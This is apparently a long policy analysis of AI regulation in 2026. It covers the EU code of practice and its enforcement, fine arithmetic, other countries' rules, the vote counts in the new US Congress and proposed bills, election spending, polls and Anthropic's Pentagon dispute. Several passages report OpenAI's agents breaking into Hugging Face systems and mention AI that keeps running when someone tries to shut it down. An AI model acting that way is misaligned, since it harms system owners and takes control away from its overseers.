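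The safety chapter asks for much more than the act's short list of duties might suggest. A signatory writes a framework for judging its models and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, a report on each new model's risks before release. It generally has to let outside experts evaluate the model as well. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send a first report within a fixed time after learning of it:

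- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health.

These deadlines would have helped only partly with the Hugging Face break-in, because the five days would not have started until OpenAI realized its role, almost a week later. Still, a company that signed the code would have a fixed reporting deadline, which American developers otherwise have only under state laws.

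OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the full code, though Google warned that the rules could slow European AI and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright chapter overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. He also thought it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. The Commission replied that companies that didn't sign would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny.

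Meta had a reasonable point about scope, because the act requires evaluations but doesn't expressly require developers of general-purpose models to bring in outside evaluators, as the code usually does. Meta could also decline to sign without breaking any law, but a company that declines may still be held to the code's contents. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has seen the requests from the companies' side. If he is right, the code is a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Unlike developers in the voluntary American testing scheme, a European developer can read the benchmark and can ask a court whether the act requires what the office wants.

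### Pressure from Washington and from European business

The US government objected to the European rules well before the Commission could enforce them. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That spring the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules treated companies the same wherever they came from.

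Many European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period.

In 2026 the EU amended the act to postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Critics called the amendments a retreat under pressure from industry and Washington. The amendments also banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting on December 2, 2026.

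American pressure is unlikely to fully explain the delay. The amendments did not change the timetable for the general-purpose rules, which fall mostly on American companies. The delay instead helped the many companies, including European ones, that use AI in hiring, lending or manufacturing. If the US government had been choosing what to postpone, it would probably have started with the general-purpose rules.

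### The first months of enforcement

The Commission began by asking companies for information. Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those questioned and describes the 30 companies' answers as being about safety.

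A developer can't safely ignore a request for information or answer it carelessly, even though the request isn't an accusation. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers don't settle the matter, officials can evaluate the model themselves and then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the start of these powers as the end of the grace period.

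The summer's break-ins gave the Commission a reason to mention its strongest powers in public. On September 11 a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it needn't rely on developers' own results (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts.

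In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. By early December there was no sign that it had fined a developer of a general-purpose model or restricted such a model under the act. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its powers. The European process is slower than the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, which took a model away from its users within hours. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This is fairer to developers, but the public might prefer the speed of the American order if a model were already helping criminals to attack hospitals.

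### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

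For the smallest company in the table, the maximum is 15 percent of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer wouldn't automatically face the full amount. Still, the formula is harsher on small companies than the American state laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover is about 11 days' sales. A company might accept that cost if breaking a rule let it release an important model a month early. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, a ban that stopped all of them would cost as much as the fine after 44 days, and would also send customers to competitors. The power to restrict a model may therefore do more than the fine to make the largest companies obey.

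The Commission has shown that it will fine American technology companies heavily. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, etailment reports. That case was about competition, where officials have decades of experience. Proving that a developer tested a model inadequately could be harder, because experts still disagree about what counts as adequate testing.

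### What binds a developer elsewhere

No other major government has quite copied the European law. The table compares what a frontier developer has to do in four other countries.

| Country | Main duty on a frontier developer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor safety incidents, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to comply |
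| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of service to the public | Officials can suspend the service |
| Japan | Cooperate with government AI policy | None |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It looks like a smaller version of the European law, with a threshold ten times as high and fines too small to matter much to a frontier developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large foreign companies have to appoint a local representative whom Korean officials can question.

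China has no single AI statute and regulates mainly through administrative rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, training data and users' rights. If a service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot can, the company must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice this works much like approval before release. Officials mostly look for forbidden political content and other harmful output. The rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, so they don't address the risk that such a model escapes from its test system.

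Japan's AI promotion law, which took full effect in September 2025, is close to the light-touch ideal. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies advice, but the law has no fines. Like the American pledges, the law relies on companies caring about their standing with officials and the public.

In the United Kingdom, the new Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation in September 2026, but the government still hasn't introduced the frontier bill, though it has the votes to pass one. In the US, by contrast, many members of Congress want a law but the president can stop it.

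### The arithmetic in the new US Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still undecided in late November (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Their Senate majority will be 56 to 44, counting two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

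A bill needs a simple majority in each house, but most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which lets the minority block them (the filibuster). If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still pass it with two-thirds of the votes in both houses. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
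|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Democrats have won 259 House seats, which leaves them 31 votes short of the number needed to override a veto. If they win all three undecided races, they would still need 28 Republican votes, or about one House Republican in six. In the Senate they need one Republican in four, so an override would probably be harder there.

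Finding four Republicans to end a filibuster looks possible. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favors strong AI rules, names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but that would help little on AI because a president who objected to the bill could still veto it.

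Trump said after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," in an interview quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He added that he was open to good ideas.

### What the voters asked for

An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Supporters of safety rules can fairly cite this, but the question combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which raise worries about electricity bills and water. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about dangerous models. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democratic victory.

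Other polls measure opinion of the technology more directly. In a September AP-NORC survey, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. That is a better sign of support for frontier rules, though it doesn't show which rules people want.

### The bills on offer

The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Every bill it leaves unfinished expires when its term ends in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce their proposals. The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model and when.

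The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill on incident reports and audits that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting, would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power. The secretary could order the suspension of a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In June Commerce had to stretch export-control law to take Anthropic's models offline. The bill would give the department a clearer power with a stated test, and would also cover unreleased models. Trahan's new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

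The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. That is easier to justify than shutting down a model because of a prediction, but it would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

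Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban's scope would depend on whether a model has to meet all the criteria or only one. If one is enough, the ban would cover models that companies sell today, because current models already speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

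Other proposals rely on liability. Bills from Trahan and from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. This would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which under existing law might have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The bills wouldn't require developers to test anything before release, although the threat of lawsuits might persuade them to. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly wants to go further and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

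The leading developers are also asking for some kind of law. Amodei's proposals of November 30 included a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Others in the industry quickly attacked the idea. On the same day, he said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. OpenAI's leaders argued for shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones.

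### Legislating under a veto

Supporters of a light touch see the veto as useful. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto should push Congress toward modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Democrats who want to pass something have a reason to consider this argument, because even a mild law would do more than a bill Trump vetoes.

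A compromise that still covers frontier safety is hard to find. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to build on the framework the White House sent to Congress in March. Its goals include protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property and preventing censorship. Congress could meet these goals without requiring a frontier developer to test a model or report an accident.

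Wiblin suggests several ways to make progress without Trump's full support. Congress could pass measures that are popular in both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers or making companies guard their models' weights against Chinese theft. It could also hold hearings and make developers' staff answer questions under oath. Senators could refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI they reject. Hearings may be the most immediately useful, since they can uncover failed safety tests that a company never published, but they don't require companies to run the tests.

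He also recommends adding AI provisions to bills that the government can't easily do without, such as the annual defense bill. He would use one to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, proper funding. Lau and colleagues report that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have already supported adding restrictions on chip exports to this year's defense bill.

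Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the military funding, so a defense bill can attract an override majority that an AI bill alone might not. But this also gives Republicans a reason to keep strict AI rules out of the bill.

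Democrats haven't yet agreed on a plan of their own. Lawmakers are still divided over whether a federal law should replace state rules, the Associated Press reported on December 4. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them. A new AI safety caucus has more than two dozen House members, including Republicans, and plans to advise Congress quickly after serious incidents.

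Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told NPR (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). The June order gives this some support, since Trump rejected it in May and signed a slightly weaker version 12 days later. But that order was voluntary, and he has consistently resisted binding rules.

Wiblin doubts that Congress will pass strong enough rules over a veto unless another incident shocks people at least as much as the attack on Hugging Face did. He expects lawmakers who know little about AI would then write rules in a hurry, with an angry public watching. He therefore wants specialists to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think.

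## Judging whether a public dispute changed policy

Wiblin thinks two events did the most to build support in Congress for acting on AI: the hacking of Hugging Face and the resignation in September 2026 of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He may be right, but the claim is hard to check. Several important events happened within weeks of each other, and a policy that follows a dispute may have had another cause.

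### A before-and-after comparison

A fair check needs a record of the policy just before the dispute, what the challenger asked for, the policy at a later date, and anything else that could explain a change. Fixing the later date in advance helps, because someone who keeps waiting will eventually find a change to attribute to the dispute. The dispute is a more likely cause if the new policy matches the demand in details that the other events don't explain.

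The table applies this method to five disputes involving Anthropic, with early December 2026 as the later date.

| Dispute | Policy before | Demand | Policy in December 2026 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No federal ban on state AI laws, but one pending in Congress | Drop the ban; set a federal transparency standard | No ban and no standard | A failed Republican compromise |
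| Capture accusation, October 2025 | White House opposed to state AI laws | Jack Clark: mandatory disclosure. David Sacks: less state regulation | Executive order against state laws; disclosure laws in three states | The earlier push for a moratorium; politics within the states |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Claude in use, with two exclusions | Keep the exclusions | Claude excluded; "any lawful use" clause standard | Hegseth's January memo; willing rival suppliers |
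| Fable 5, June 2026 | Voluntary review before release | Lift the export controls; follow a transparent process | Controls lifted; review rules still secret | Anthropic's new classifier; protests from security specialists |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Voluntary testing, no White House pledge on audits | Outside evaluators, limits on pace, international agreements | Voluntary pledge on audits, no limit on pace | Hacking incidents, Coxon's resignation, public opinion, the election |

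Anthropic got part of what it wanted on both the moratorium and Fable 5, but it had many allies each time. The Senate vote on the moratorium was too lopsided for any single company's opposition to have been decisive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, which explains the decision better than the company's public statements do.

The Pentagon contract is the clearest case of a dispute changing policy, and the change went against Anthropic. Hegseth designated the company after it refused his terms, though he had ordered the "any lawful use" clause weeks earlier. Anthropic had also pledged $20 million to Public First, a political group that supports candidates who favor stricter AI oversight, on February 12, twelve days before Hegseth's ultimatum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to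 elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). No public evidence shows that the pledge influenced Hegseth, but it could have added to the administration's hostility.

This comparison covers only quarrels that became public. Companies and officials settle many disagreements privately, and those may turn out quite differently.

### What produced the Accord

The hardest case to judge is the White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed 17 days after Dario Amodei published his essay. Three days after the essay appeared, two senior officials spoke with Anthropic's Tom Brown about AI safety. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Amodei had dinner with Trump on a Sunday, apparently September 27, two days before the signing. The Accord also calls for external auditors or evaluators, similar to the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan.

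That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because outside audits weren't a new idea. A bipartisan draft bill had proposed them in June, and Illinois had required them in July. Amodei's more distinctive demand was to slow progress, which the Accord doesn't mention. Trump had also called fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules, and the Accord contains no binding ones. The change that needs explaining is therefore fairly small, because Trump already liked voluntary arrangements before he agreed to this one.

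The hacking incidents are a good explanation for the companies' promise that their models wouldn't hack other systems "in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. But the Accord came more than two months after that attack, so the attack alone doesn't explain the timing. Developers had also begun to talk before the essay. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, The Straits Times reported.

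Coxon resigned days before the essay appeared, so the timing can't distinguish the effects of his resignation from those of the essay. The same report credits his resignation with bringing worries about advanced AI into the mainstream.

Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the election. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to push back on negative messages about AI before the vote, according to people familiar with the matter. In an August memo quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, the Republican Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. But the memo was about data centers, and a pledge to audit AI models does nothing about electricity bills. The election gave Trump a reason to do something about AI, but it doesn't explain why he chose audits.

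These causes also overlap, because Amodei wrote his essay partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack may have influenced the White House through it. A better question is whether the Accord would have existed without the essay. Some kind of pledge seems likely even then, given the incidents and the approaching vote. The essay may have made the pledge come sooner or added outside auditors to it, but the public evidence isn't strong enough to be confident of either.

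Private records could settle much of this, and dated drafts of the Accord would be the most useful. If White House staff had a draft that included external auditors before September 12, the essay didn't start the process. If the auditors first appeared in drafts written after the dinner, Amodei would have a good claim to credit for that clause. Notes of the September 15 call, messages between the companies and the White House, and any polling that Trump's advisers showed him would also help. So would sworn testimony from Brown, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff.

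The public can't request most presidential records until five years after an administration ends, which is January 2034 for this one. Congress can request them sooner, but Trump could claim executive privilege over advice he received. The six companies may be an easier source, since they hold copies of what they sent and received. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will "need to plant new forests" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

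### Lobbying and election money

Federal lobbying disclosures are weak evidence of influence. Companies report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to say which side they took, so Macedoni and Weinberger had to infer it with a classifier. In 2024, before any of the five disputes, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. If spending alone determined policy, Meta would have had far more influence than the other two.

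The companies and their investors spent much more on the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wants a single, light national framework, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

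| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled at the time | 10 (59%) |

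Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. To measure the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare the candidates it backed with similar ones who got none.

Public First also supported some winning candidates because they already agreed with it. Two of them, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written state AI laws before the group helped them reach Congress, so it can't take credit for their views.

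The best-known contest was the June congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. This one race doesn't show whether he would have won without Leading the Future's ads.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

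People can easily overestimate the effect of money on an election. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a Brockman-backed super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. He says in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) that a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that much money. The ads must have hurt him, but the margin was so wide that he might well have lost without them.

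Many of the ads on both sides didn't mention AI. One praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise of a Utah congresswoman. Even if such ads decided an election, we couldn't infer from the result what voters think about AI rules.

Both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an Intercept analysis of federal records, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and that, by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Democratic wave in November is therefore poor evidence about either network's power. In one late exception, two committees tied to Leading the Future spent a combined $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican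 Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The donors will learn more about what their spending achieved when Congress votes on AI bills. Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped have already disappointed it. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but backed the kind of state rules its donors oppose. Still, it needs fewer allies in Congress than Public First does, because 41 senators can block most bills.

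### What polls show about AI rules

Americans supported AI rules before most of these disputes began. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,400 adults, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred to keep the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents. Most people in both parties supported safety rules well before Sacks and Clark argued in public or Amodei wrote his essay, so the disputes didn't create that support, though they may have made people care more about the subject.

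The Gallup question mentions slower development but not its possible drawbacks, such as a smaller lead over China. Some people might have answered differently if it had mentioned one. The question also doesn't measure whether they would accept audits, licensing or a limit on training, which are very different rules.

More recent polls suggest people are uneasy about AI itself. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Someone can believe that and still distrust the government to regulate AI, so the result doesn't measure support for any rule.

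The November results alone don't show that AI decided any of the races. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign in Ohio and beat Husted, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in places where AI was a minor issue. HR NEWS also reports that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. To show that AI decided the Ohio race, a pollster would need to find enough voters who switched sides because of it to account for Brown's margin.

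The election could change policy even if AI didn't decide a single race, because politicians may act on the belief that it did. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money.

### What the conflict cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave its largest estimates of the damage when it sued the government in March. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). He estimated that hundreds of millions were at risk from Defense Department work alone. The larger figure was based on many other customers also leaving, and it depended on how broadly they interpreted Hegseth's ban.

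Anthropic had already lost three deals worth over $180 million that were close to signing. Three of its customers, all government contractors, ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

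The company had a motive to stress these losses, because it had to show irreparable harm to get an injunction. Rao's larger forecast was also never fully tested, because in late March Judge Lin blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. But she didn't block the separate designation under the 2018 act, so contractors still faced a ban on using Claude in Pentagon work.

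Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's order and the designation, but that government contracts provided less than 1 percent of its revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's further warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the possible actions included investigations, licensing restrictions and visa decisions against its staff. US officials had approved 219 people for H-1B work visas with the company since 2021.

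These warnings don't prove that the dispute had already hurt the company much. Firms list possible dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. SpaceX also warned in its filing that worse relations with the government could hurt its business. Mint considers Anthropic's warning broader because it extends to customers and partners outside government. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Anthropic had no plans to change its behavior, so the company apparently thought the risk was worth taking.

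Its revenue grew fast during the conflict. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47 percent more than in the second. That implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second.

Growth doesn't show that the designation did no harm. The harm is

revenue without the designation − actual revenue,

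and nobody can observe the first number. Suppose the designation cost Anthropic $3 billion by the end of September. Without it, the company would have earned $36.24 billion, so it would have lost about 8 percent of its revenue. That would be a very large loss, but it would be almost impossible to see in a series that more than doubled in one quarter.

The true figure could also be small. Anthropic may have sold other customers the computing power it had set aside for those it lost, and the publicity may have attracted buyers who admired its stand.

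A better estimate would compare customers that sell to the Pentagon with similar customers that don't. If both groups' spending on Claude had been growing at the same rate before February, and the contractors' spending then fell behind, the gap would be a reasonable estimate of the harm to Anthropic's business with contractors. Anthropic has the billing records to make this comparison. The comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups, such as damage to the company's general reputation.

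The November listing is an even worse guide to the harm than revenue. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But investors' estimates of the company's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors lowered their estimates after a briefing on the company's finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent.

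The company's shares also didn't trade publicly before the designation, so there is no earlier price to compare with. Now that they do, a D.C. Circuit ruling could provide a cleaner test. If the court unexpectedly throws out the designation and the share price rises that day by more than the rest of the market, the extra rise would suggest how much investors thought the designation was costing the company.

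### How other developers reacted

The government's treatment of Anthropic may have discouraged other developers from limiting how the military uses their models. Seventeen former national security officials argued this in an October brief asking the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They wrote that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their prediction is plausible, but the passages that MeriTalk reports include no example of a developer that had already dropped a safeguard for this reason.

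OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with Hegseth and gained the State Department's business soon afterwards. OpenAI's rivals could see that accepting the government's terms brought in business. A researcher would need each company's Pentagon contracts and usage policies from before and after February 27 to find out whether those rivals softened their own terms. The "any lawful use" clause probably removed some limits, but a developer may have kept others by training its model to refuse certain tasks.

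Others in the industry supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities, warning that the government's actions could chill debate among people who understand the technology. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined another brief. Trade associations let companies support a competitor without criticizing the Pentagon under their own names, which may matter to those that want its contracts. A company that stayed out of the case may have been afraid, agreed with the Pentagon, or been glad to see a rival in trouble, and we can't tell which from its silence alone.

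Developers spoke more freely about safety in general. In September Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly endorsed pacing AI, even though Trump was rejecting it. But a chief executive can praise caution without giving up a sale, while Anthropic's exclusions directly limited what a customer could do. The designation may therefore have discouraged developers from restricting military uses, but not from talking about the dangers of AI.
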